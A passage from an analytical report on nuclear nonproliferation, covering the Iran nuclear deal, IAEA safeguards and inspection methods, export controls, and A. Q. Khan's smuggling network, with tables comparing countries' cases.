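Iran had a far larger programme. After the IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

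Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, in the form of uranium hexafluoride gas. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and could use only 5,060 of them for enrichment for ten years. It also removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. Iran agreed to let inspectors continuously monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25, and to give them the wider access set out in the Additional Protocol. In return, the other parties lifted their main nuclear sanctions.

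Negotiators measured the agreement by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb itself would take longer. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits. Iran slightly exceeded its heavy water allowance twice in 2016 and corrected this both times. President Trump nevertheless withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for another year while European governments tried and failed to preserve its trade.

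In July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits on both its stock and its enrichment level. It began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021, two months after it reduced the inspectors' access. By 2023 American officials estimated breakout time at about two weeks. In February 2025 Iran had about 275 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contained some 165 kilograms of uranium-235. By the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms per weapon, that was enough for more than six weapons, though Iran would have had to enrich it further for a standard design. The UN sanctions returned later in 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

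The order of events is strong evidence that the agreement restrained Iran while both sides kept it. Critics fairly object that it left Iran with its centrifuges and expertise, and that Iran could legally have expanded enrichment in the 2030s. Nobody knows what Iran would have done then, but the withdrawal in 2018 removed the limits years before they were due to expire and put nothing in their place.

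### What made a bargain last

The seven countries differ in what outsiders offered and threatened, and in who could cheat.

| State | Offered | Threatened | Room to cheat | Changes of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Fighter jets, without nuclear conditions | Loss of American support, in 1963 | Israel hid a plant from visitors | Nixon dropped Kennedy's pressure |
| India | A reactor and heavy water | An end to Canadian cooperation | India called its explosion peaceful | Nehru's government made the promise and his daughter's broke it |
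| Pakistan | $3.2 billion in aid | Loss of that aid | Pakistan advanced in secret and Washington certified anyway | The programme survived coups and elections |
| North Korea | Oil, reactors and better relations | Sanctions and possibly air strikes | North Korea sought enrichment and the US could delay its side | The deal collapsed under George W. Bush |
| South Africa | An end to isolation, with no formal deal | Continued isolation | It could have hidden material | Mandela kept the decision |
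| Libya | Trade and diplomatic relations | Sanctions and perhaps invasion | Little, once the equipment had left | Gaddafi fell after the equipment had gone |
| Iran | Relief from sanctions | Renewed sanctions | Iran could hide a site and the US could restore sanctions | Trump left the deal |

Disarmament was generally harder to reverse in the successes than in the failures, while the size of the offer does not distinguish them. South Africa destroyed its bombs and Libya handed over its equipment, so a later leader who wanted to restart either program would have faced years of work. North Korea and Iran kept most of what they needed to resume, and the United States could decide on its own to stop oil shipments to North Korea or restore sanctions on Iran. Each side's best protection was the other's continued interest in the deal, which an election could end.

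Negotiators should not necessarily have insisted on dismantlement everywhere. De Klerk and Gaddafi had already decided that their programmes were doing them more harm than good. Leaders in North Korea and Iran had not, and would probably have refused the same terms. A freeze may be the most that a government can get from a state that still wants the option of a bomb, and the North Korean freeze still held for eight years.

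None of the failures points to a need for mass surveillance. In Israel, the missing evidence was inside a building. An American diplomat suggested in 1963 that detecting a crash programme would require carefully watching "the dozen or so top scientists". In Pakistan and North Korea, officials had found the illicit work and disagreed about what to do next.

### Did Libya and Ukraine teach states to keep the bomb?

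In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who was killed that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said that Libya's disarmament was a trick to leave the country open to attack. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The argument from both cases is that a leader who gives up nuclear weapons loses the only protection that a great power cannot withdraw.

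One reply is that neither country had a working deterrent to give up. This is much more convincing for Libya than for Ukraine. Libya was years from a bomb, and an unfinished programme might have brought an attack sooner. Ukraine had warheads, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. It also had missile factories and weapons specialists, so it might eventually have gained control of some warheads, at the risk of Western sanctions and Russian force.

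The timing also counts against a simple version of the argument. North Korea tested its first two bombs before NATO attacked Libya, so Gaddafi's fall cannot be why it built them. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, after Gaddafi's death and the seizure of Crimea. The lesson could still persuade states to keep weapons they already have. In May 2018, when Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea, a North Korean vice foreign minister rejected the comparison and threatened to cancel a summit. North Korea may have feared the same fate, or it may have used Libya to justify a decision it had made long before.

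Iran's case shows that a state bargaining over its nuclear programme risks losing promised economic benefits as well as being invaded. Russia broke the promise Ukraine had relied on, and a new American president withdrew Iran's sanctions relief while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Better monitoring of nuclear sites would not have prevented either reversal. A state that wants to trade away its programme needs some assurance that the other side will keep its commitments, and inspectors had no way to provide that under the agreements with North Korea and Iran.

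## Inspection records

Inspectors can check whether a state is telling the truth about its nuclear material, though they cannot make an agreement last. The IAEA has a good record of verifying the material that states declare, but a much worse record of finding what they hide. It rewrote its rules in the 1990s after missing most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

### Closing the books

Soon after the NPT came into force, the IAEA's board of governors negotiated standard safeguards terms that provided for seals and cameras as well as inspections (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). A state first reports all its nuclear material to the IAEA, then reports each change, normally within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. It also supplies the design of every plant, which inspectors use to decide where to measure.

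About once a year the plant's operator measures everything on hand and works out a balance:

remainder = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include anything the plant produces, and shipments include measured waste. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". It should be zero in a plant that handles countable items, such as a power reactor with its fuel assemblies, but it almost never is in a plant that handles liquids, powders or gas. Every weighing and laboratory analysis has a small error, some material sticks inside pipes and filters, and some leaves in waste that is hard to measure. The remainder can even be negative, so that the plant seems to have gained material.

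Inspectors therefore compare the remainder with the error they would expect if the operator measured honestly. The IAEA's standards, which date from the 1970s, put this error at 0.2 per cent for an enrichment plant and 1 per cent for a plant that separates plutonium. These figures are standard deviations, so an honest operator's remainder should fall within that distance of zero about two-thirds of the time.

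Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Suppose inspectors set their alarm so that measurement error alone would trigger it one year in twenty. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the alarm goes off when about 132 kilograms (1.645 × 80) appear to be missing. Someone who took 8 kilograms, enough for one weapon, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a theft, about 263 kilograms (3.29 × 80) would have to be taken.

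A plant can reduce the problem by closing its material balance more often. In one month the same plant would separate about 670 kilograms, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kilograms. This helps more against a sudden theft than a slow one, because an instrument that always reads slightly low makes the same error every month, and over twelve months these add up to the full yearly error. Operators also have to estimate how much material is still inside the machinery at the end of each month.

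In 2003 the Japanese government said that the accounts of its older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, were short by 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3 per cent of what the plant should have separated since 1977. Officials later cut the figure to 59 kilograms by attributing most of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone took the plutonium, but 59 kilograms is more than seven significant quantities.

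Uranium in sealed cylinders is much easier to account for. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. An error of 0.2 per cent would be about half a kilogram of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb. But precise accounts are useful only while inspectors can reach the material, and they have been unable to check this stock since they left Iran that month.

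### Seals, cameras and visits

Inspectors cannot measure everything on every visit, so they use seals and cameras to show that material they have already measured has stayed where it was. The simpler seals join the ends of a wire and have unique markings. Others send a signal round a loop of optical fibre and record each opening. An inspector has to examine the container as well as the seal, since a thief could cut through the side. A broken seal does not prove theft, because workers sometimes break one by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors measure the material again to find out whether any is missing.

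The IAEA also plans for operators who might falsify records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors guard against borrowing by visiting both plants at nearly the same time.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, 1 to 3 months for used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA assumes the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, so most states would take longer.

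The standard agreement also protects states from too much inspection. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, although they may make some routine visits unannounced. A reactor need not accept more than 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plutonium plant, the annual limit in person-days is 30 times the square root of the number of kilograms it handles, or 450 person-days if that is greater. The limit for a plant handling 8 tonnes a year is about 2,700 person-days, so a few large plants can take up much of the inspectors' time.

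### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors usually went twice a year to Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, to check the highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors, and they always found the fuel there. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and most specialists thought obsolete. Iraq was building undeclared, full-size enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. Its scientists also separated a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha, some of it from fuel that they had secretly irradiated in an inspected reactor.

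The inspectors did not see this work because their routine visits covered only the points that the IAEA and Iraq had agreed on. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information about where to look. An American government report, quoted by Mayhew and colleagues, had warned in 1946 that inspections added to otherwise uncontrolled national nuclear programmes "will not be an adequate safeguard".

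After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June they photographed a convoy of trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. By the autumn they had documents on bomb design. They also learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash programme to take uranium from the inspected fuel and make a single weapon. It hoped to extract the uranium between two inspections, but the war interrupted the work.

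Iraq's crash programme is some of the best evidence about whether safeguards deter anyone. For most of the 1980s Iraq left its inspected fuel alone and spent heavily on secret plants, which suggests that its leaders thought inspectors would notice if fuel was taken. They decided to use the fuel when they expected a war and cared less about getting caught. Inspections had made the easier way to get a bomb unattractive but still possible, and had done almost nothing to stop the secret plants. Libya and Syria later hid nuclear projects from inspectors too.

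### Particles on a cloth

Work in Iraq after the war helped show that inspectors could learn a lot from dust. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium releases tiny particles that settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to remove completely. The IAEA made environmental sampling a regular part of safeguards in the mid-1990s.

An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth from a kit packed in a clean room. A second inspector handles everything else, so that only one person touches the cloth. Before they go in, they may wipe their own hands and clothes to show whether they brought contamination with them. Laboratories test each cloth for radioactivity and then look for individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, because an average over the whole cloth might hide one suspicious particle among thousands of ordinary ones. By measuring the isotopes in a single particle,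 they can tell whether it came from natural uranium, reactor fuel or weapons-grade material.

Inspectors had already used chemical samples to catch North Korea misreporting its plutonium in 1992. North Korea first let inspectors check its nuclear material that year, seven years after joining the NPT. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped equipment in the reprocessing plant to collect residue.

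The samples contained a kind of clock. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so it starts to build up again from zero after each separation. Ignoring the much slower decay of the americium itself, the number of atoms of americium-241 for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is

ratio = exp(0.0483 × t) − 1

where t is the time in years since the separation. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after three. The North Korean samples had several different ages, which implied that the country had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the plutonium also failed to match those in the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel.

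This proved that the declaration was false, but it could not show whether the missing plutonium weighed grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, which it had identified with the help of American satellite pictures. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had done about as well as anyone could have asked. Governments had to decide what to do next, and they eventually negotiated the freeze of 1994.

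In Iran the samples were harder to interpret. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026) dates the discovery of highly enriched uranium at an electrical plant to August 2003. The plant was a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran had refused to allow sampling for several months and had then renovated the building. Iran said the particles had come into the country on imported centrifuge parts. That October it admitted it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop, which it had previously denied. But in 2005 Pakistan, where the imported parts came from, gave the IAEA similar parts to test, and the results supported a foreign origin for most of the contamination, as Iran had claimed.

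So the particles exposed undeclared work, although they did not mean that Iran had made weapons-grade uranium. They can also turn up late. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had still not given technically credible explanations for signs of undeclared material and activities at three other places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA judged that these had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. A finding about twenty years after the event helps in judging a government's honesty, but it comes too late to stop the work.

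### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA began its response to Iraq in 1993 with a review called Programme 93+2. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked that a state's declaration was correct, meaning that the declared material was where the state said it was. They now also wanted to check that the declaration was complete. The IAEA could make some of the necessary changes under its existing agreements, but the others required new legal powers, which it set out in the model Additional Protocol of 1997.

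Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing even where no nuclear material is involved, its factories for parts such as centrifuge rotors, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter any place on such a site with two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection, or with a day's notice otherwise. They may look around, take samples, measure radiation and examine certain records.

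At Tuwaitha these powers would have let inspectors walk from the reactors to the buildings where Iraq was working on enrichment. They would have helped less at Tarmiya, because the IAEA would still have needed a reason to suspect the site before asking to see it.

South Korea provides a better test, since its Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004. That August the government reported that scientists at its atomic energy institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent. It also acknowledged that scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. IAEA samples from the late 1990s had already raised questions about the plutonium, but inspectors and the government took years to settle them. The IAEA's board of governors expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council.

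The amounts were thousands of times too small for a weapon, and the government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The case supports the protocol, because a broader duty to declare led a state to disclose work that ordinary inspections had missed. It also shows that inspectors can overlook experiments this small for years, even in a country they visit often.

The protocol still limits where inspectors can go. The IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything a state declares under the protocol. Inspectors normally need a specific question to resolve before they can enter a place the state has not listed, and a state that cannot provide access may offer another way to answer the question. States can also insist on "managed access", which means covering equipment or choosing the inspectors' route to protect commercial and military secrets, as long as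 inspectors can still do their job. The protocol gives the IAEA no clear authority over weapons research that uses no nuclear material, such as computer simulations of a bomb or tests of conventional explosives.

The main limit of the Additional Protocol is that a state can decline to sign it. Iran applied it without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021. The IAEA can still use its older power to request a special inspection, but it has seldom done so. Romania welcomed one in 1992, after its revolution, because the new government wanted to expose what the old one had done. North Korea refused one the following year, which showed that the power has little effect on a government prepared to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

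### A conclusion for each state

Every year the IAEA combines its inspection results with satellite images, public information and whatever other governments have told it, and draws a conclusion about each state. The wording varies with the agreement the state has signed. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's annual statement, gives most of the figures for 2025:

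| States | Number | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and an Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards and an Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards only | 32 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
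| Old agreements for states with little or no nuclear material | 11 | None |
| Recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected plants stayed in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities |

The IAEA reports on Iran separately, and including it brings the total to 190 states. North Korea is not among them, and three small NPT members have yet to bring an agreement into force.

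In the 1980s Iraq passed its inspections because its declared nuclear material was in place, even though it was also doing undeclared nuclear work. This is why it matters whether the IAEA concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use or only that its declared material is. The stronger conclusion, about all material, means only that inspectors looked across the whole country and found no sign of undeclared material or activity. Only 75 of the 182 states with full safeguards received it for 2025, and for most of the others the IAEA did not rule out hidden work. Many of these countries have little or no nuclear industry, so counting them all exaggerates the danger.

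The IAEA drew conclusions for 179 states for 2025, down from 189 for 2023, mainly because it stopped accepting an outdated version of the agreement for states with very little nuclear material. The IAEA says the old text limits its inspectors too much to support any conclusion.

### The size of the inspectorate

In 2025 IAEA inspectors worked at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations and spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to figures from Rafael Grossi in Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per location, and the IAEA counts travel and rest as days in the field. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International also reported over 14,000 days for 2023, when there were about a hundred fewer locations to cover.

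The equipment is modest as well. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The agency has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN, but only about 300 are inspectors, and many of the others work on subjects such as reactor safety and cancer treatment. Its regular budget for verification is roughly €160 million a year.

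So few inspectors can cover so many sites partly because machines do much of the monitoring. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The other reason is that each state does most of the measuring and bookkeeping itself, and inspectors check a sample of the results.

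### Whom inspectors watch

Inspectors observe the staff of nuclear plants more than anyone else. They read the operator's records, check the instruments and watch workers take measurements. Their cameras point at places such as storage ponds and the openings through which material could leave, so anyone who works there may appear in the pictures. Inspectors also deal with the officials who keep the state's nuclear accounts. In countries with an Additional Protocol, they may visit uranium mines, research laboratories and factories that make nuclear equipment.

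When the IAEA investigates a suspected weapons programme, inspectors sometimes ask to interview scientists, but neither the standard agreement nor the protocol gives them a general right to question anyone. Iraqi scientists had to answer questions because the Security Council had imposed special terms on their country. Iran was under no such terms, and it refused for years to let inspectors meet Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist they believed had led its weapons research. A state can also reject individual inspectors before they arrive.

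None of this requires the IAEA to follow ordinary citizens or read their messages. The closest its rules come to blanket monitoring is wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil and vegetation across a region to look for signs of a hidden nuclear facility. Even that would not monitor the people living there, and the IAEA's board of governors has never approved its use.

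The inspectors' own methods therefore fit the claim that governments can control nuclear weapons without mass surveillance. But the IAEA also accepts information from national intelligence services, and it had outside help finding several of the sites where its inspectors made their most important discoveries.

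## Records of export controls and smuggling

A hidden enrichment plant needs pumps, special metals and precise machine tools, and few states make all of these. Export controls give governments a chance to refuse a sale, or at least to notice it. Iraq, Pakistan and Libya all evaded these controls. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the US State Department, argues that many countries no longer need to evade them because they could build basic centrifuges on their own.

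### Lists and licences

Article III.2 of the NPT forbids members to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using fissile material, unless safeguards cover that material. The treaty does not specify the equipment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. The group, which became known as the Zangger Committee, drew up a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards.

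India's 1974 nuclear explosion persuaded the main suppliers that they needed stricter rules and had to include France, which was then outside the NPT. Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Its guidelines have two parts (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The first covers goods made for nuclear use, known as the trigger list, and the second covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools that can make either car parts or centrifuge parts. Members added the second part in 1992. That year they also agreed to sell trigger-list goods only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, a rule they later waived for India.

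Each member writes the guidelines, which are not a treaty, into its own law and decides on its own licences. A firm that wants to export a listed machine tool tells its national licensing office who is buying it, who will use it and what for. It usually attaches a certificate in which the user promises not to pass the machine on. Officials compare the names with intelligence and with licence refusals that other members have reported, and an embassy may later send someone to check that the machine is where it should be. Under "catch-all" rules, a firm also needs a licence for unlisted goods if it knows, or officials have told it, that the goods may be going to a weapons programme. The United States now controls AI chips in much the same way.

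Until 2004, a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group had little obligation to control dual-use exports. That April, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and to maintain effective export controls. A committee collects reports on what each state has done, but it cannot punish a state that does little.

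### Iraq's purchases in Europe

Iraq made many of its nuclear purchases in Western Europe in the 1980s. Its buyers worked through front companies, gave innocent reasons for their orders and bought some parts unfinished so that suppliers would not recognise them. The trigger lists barely covered electromagnetic enrichment, an old method that Iraq was trying to revive. Iraq also sought to build centrifuges, and hired German engineers who had worked on the European design. A German court later convicted one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason.

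Some governments knew more than their licensing decisions suggest. In 1987 an Iraqi front company bought Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry. The British government had information from the licensing files and intelligence that the company's machines were going to weapons factories. One of the company's directors was also informing the British secret service. Ministers still let the company keep exporting to Iraq because they wanted the trade. Customs officers prosecuted three of its executives anyway, but the trial collapsed in 1992 after a former minister, Alan Clark, admitted in court that the government had known.

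In March 1990, a joint British and American customs sting ended with arrests at Heathrow airport over electrical parts bound for Iraq and suited to nuclear weapons. By then, Iraq's purchases had taken it a long way towards having enrichment plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its dual-use list in response to what inspectors found in Iraq after the 1991 war.

### How Khan built his network

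Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began as the same kind of buyer. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) distinguishes what was known from what was only suspected. In May 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Within a week he visited its plant at Almelo without the proper clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's test, he wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto offering his services. Later that year his employers asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, which gave him unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

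Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started work, because he asked about things outside his job. In October 1975 his firm moved him away from enrichment work. Two months later he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 supplier companies. The contacts may have been as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan then knew whom to ask for parts. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, so they could keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned.

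Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978. In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence services did not notice that he had started to export. Until then, buyers had mostly relied on friendly governments, theft, or individual companies. Now they could get enrichment equipment, supplier contacts and even a bomb design from Khan alone.

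Iran was Khan's first known customer. It agreed to a deal in about 1987 and received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995. Khan's chief lieutenant, the Sri Lankan businessman B. S. A. Tahir, later told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, for two containers of used centrifuge parts. Iraq apparently received an offer in late 1990 that included a bomb design, but suspected a sting and turned it down.

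Less is known about Khan's dealings with North Korea. He went there at least 13 times, and investigators suspect that he traded centrifuge technology for help with missiles. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) estimates that North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges, plus measuring equipment, in about 2000.

Libya bought the most, and its records are the fullest because it opened them when it disarmed. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but the official who met him thought the technology was too demanding for the country. A deal around 1990 brought only information, which the Libyans considered poor value. In 1997 they received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In 2000 they ordered 5,000 of a better model and later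 doubled the order.

A plant of that size needed about a million parts. Tahir signed a $13 million contract with the Malaysian company SCOPE, which later said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that a South African workshop built a system to run 1,000 centrifuges.

### Watching and the seizure

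British intelligence had scattered clues about Khan's sales during the 1990s, and by early 2000 it had concluded that he was at the centre of an international network. In ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals Were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025), James Lawler, who led the CIA's operation against Khan, admitted that "we were very slow". The CIA had thought of Khan as Pakistan's supplier and had not imagined he would sell to others.

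Even after 2000, the British and Americans held back for more than three years because they wanted to identify all the customers before alerting any of them. According to the IAEA, Libya in the meantime received about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, then a machine workshop, then documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. From December 2002 it also received large quantities of centrifuge parts.

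On 4 October 2003 the German-flagged ship BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, on its way from Dubai to Tripoli. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers, and American military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse. They held thousands of centrifuge parts from Malaysia. The officials missed another container, which reached Libya the following March, and the Libyans reported it themselves. By then A. Q. Khan had confessed on Pakistani television and President Pervez Musharraf had pardoned him.

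The delay is easier to defend with hindsight, because Libya renounced its programme two months after the seizure, when most of what it had bought was still in crates. A more capable customer could have built a working plant during the three years of watching. The watchers also could not take back the weapon design, which Khan or his partners may have copied for others.

Pakistan insisted Khan had acted alone. Lawler believes Khan was paying certain generals and leaders, but does not believe he was carrying out state policy. No foreign investigator was able to question Khan directly, so neither account has been properly tested.

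### Controls enforced country by country

The IAEA traced the equipment for Libya to companies and individuals in 13 countries. Eight of these countries, including Germany, Japan, Switzerland and South Africa, belonged to the suppliers' group by 2003, so membership evidently did not guarantee enforcement. The other five were Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* lists South Africa among the countries with weak controls that the network sought out. It says the network shipped goods there and elsewhere with false end-user papers, then secretly sent them on.

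Officials in each country saw only a fragment of the trade. A licensing officer in Europe might see a machine tool going to Dubai, and a Malaysian official might see metal parts that no Malaysian law at the time specifically controlled. Dawn reported that Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said one country could supply the design, a second the parts, a third the port and a fourth the assembly, all for a customer in a fifth. Stopping the trade required someone to put the fragments together, and in this case spies rather than licensing offices did so.

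The prosecutions were just as fragmented. Courts in several countries convicted Khan's partners but mostly gave them light sentences. The United States objected to the Swiss investigation of the Tinners, a family of engineers who had supplied Khan and later worked for the CIA. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2011) argued that Washington pressed for the destruction of evidence to protect its officers and to hide how much nuclear information the network had already spread. American officials said they were protecting intelligence operations and keeping the information from terrorists. Both explanations could be true, but the destruction made it harder for outsiders to check how fully the effort against the network had succeeded.

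### Kemp's objection

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that even perfect enforcement would no longer stop most states. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and Kemp thinks nearly any country could now build one without foreign help or controlled materials. He studied centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of them succeeded without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 needed only modest resources, which many developing countries could match.

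Kemp also draws on once-secret government studies. One American contractor estimated that an advanced industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges, and a country with less industry, such as Brazil or Israel, about six, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. If those estimates were right, having less industry would delay a country by only about a year.

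He accepts that export controls slow states down, keep them from building high-performance centrifuges, and help to block other routes to the bomb, and he does not want to abolish them. But he thinks governments rely on them too much and pay too little attention to why states want weapons. In MIT News' *3 Questions* he adds that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as states that did not. Hymans similarly blamed bad management for most of the failures since 1970.

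The twenty histories are strong evidence that centrifuge technology has spread, but weaker evidence about states determined to cheat. Several of the successful countries, such as Italy and Sweden, never built weapons and had little reason to hide their research. Getting a centrifuge to work is also much easier than running thousands of them in secret. Kemp answers that a small centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. If he is right, a capable state could evade both the export controls and the inspectors, and nobody would know to include it in the sample.

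### Did the controls buy time?

Defenders of export controls can accept most of this and still argue that delay is valuable because it leaves time for outside pressure or a change of leader. Comparing Khan's customers gives a rough check on this argument, since they all worked from versions of the same European designs. The table uses dates from Laufer and RUSI, the IAEA's findings on Libya, and the tests Iran later admitted to inspectors.

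| Country | Received the technology | First known result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | December 1975 | Enriched uranium in April 1978 | Just over 2 years |
| Iran | About 1987 | Tested centrifuges with uranium in 1999 | About 12 years |
| Libya | About 1990 | Ran one centrifuge, without uranium, in 2000 | About 10 years |
| North Korea | About 2000 | Showed visitors a plant with some 2,000 centrifuges in 2010 | At most 10 years |

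Pakistan was by far the fastest, and it did its early buying before suppliers tightened their lists, which fits the case for export controls. But Pakistan also had Khan, who had seen centrifuges working. Libya lost at least five years by choosing to turn down his first offer. *Case Study* (2005), by the American commission that reviewed intelligence on Libya, reports that analysts credited sanctions with hampering Libya's purchases but also pointed to its lack of industry and trained scientists. Controls probably lengthened the later programmes, though the size of the effect is not clear from the table.

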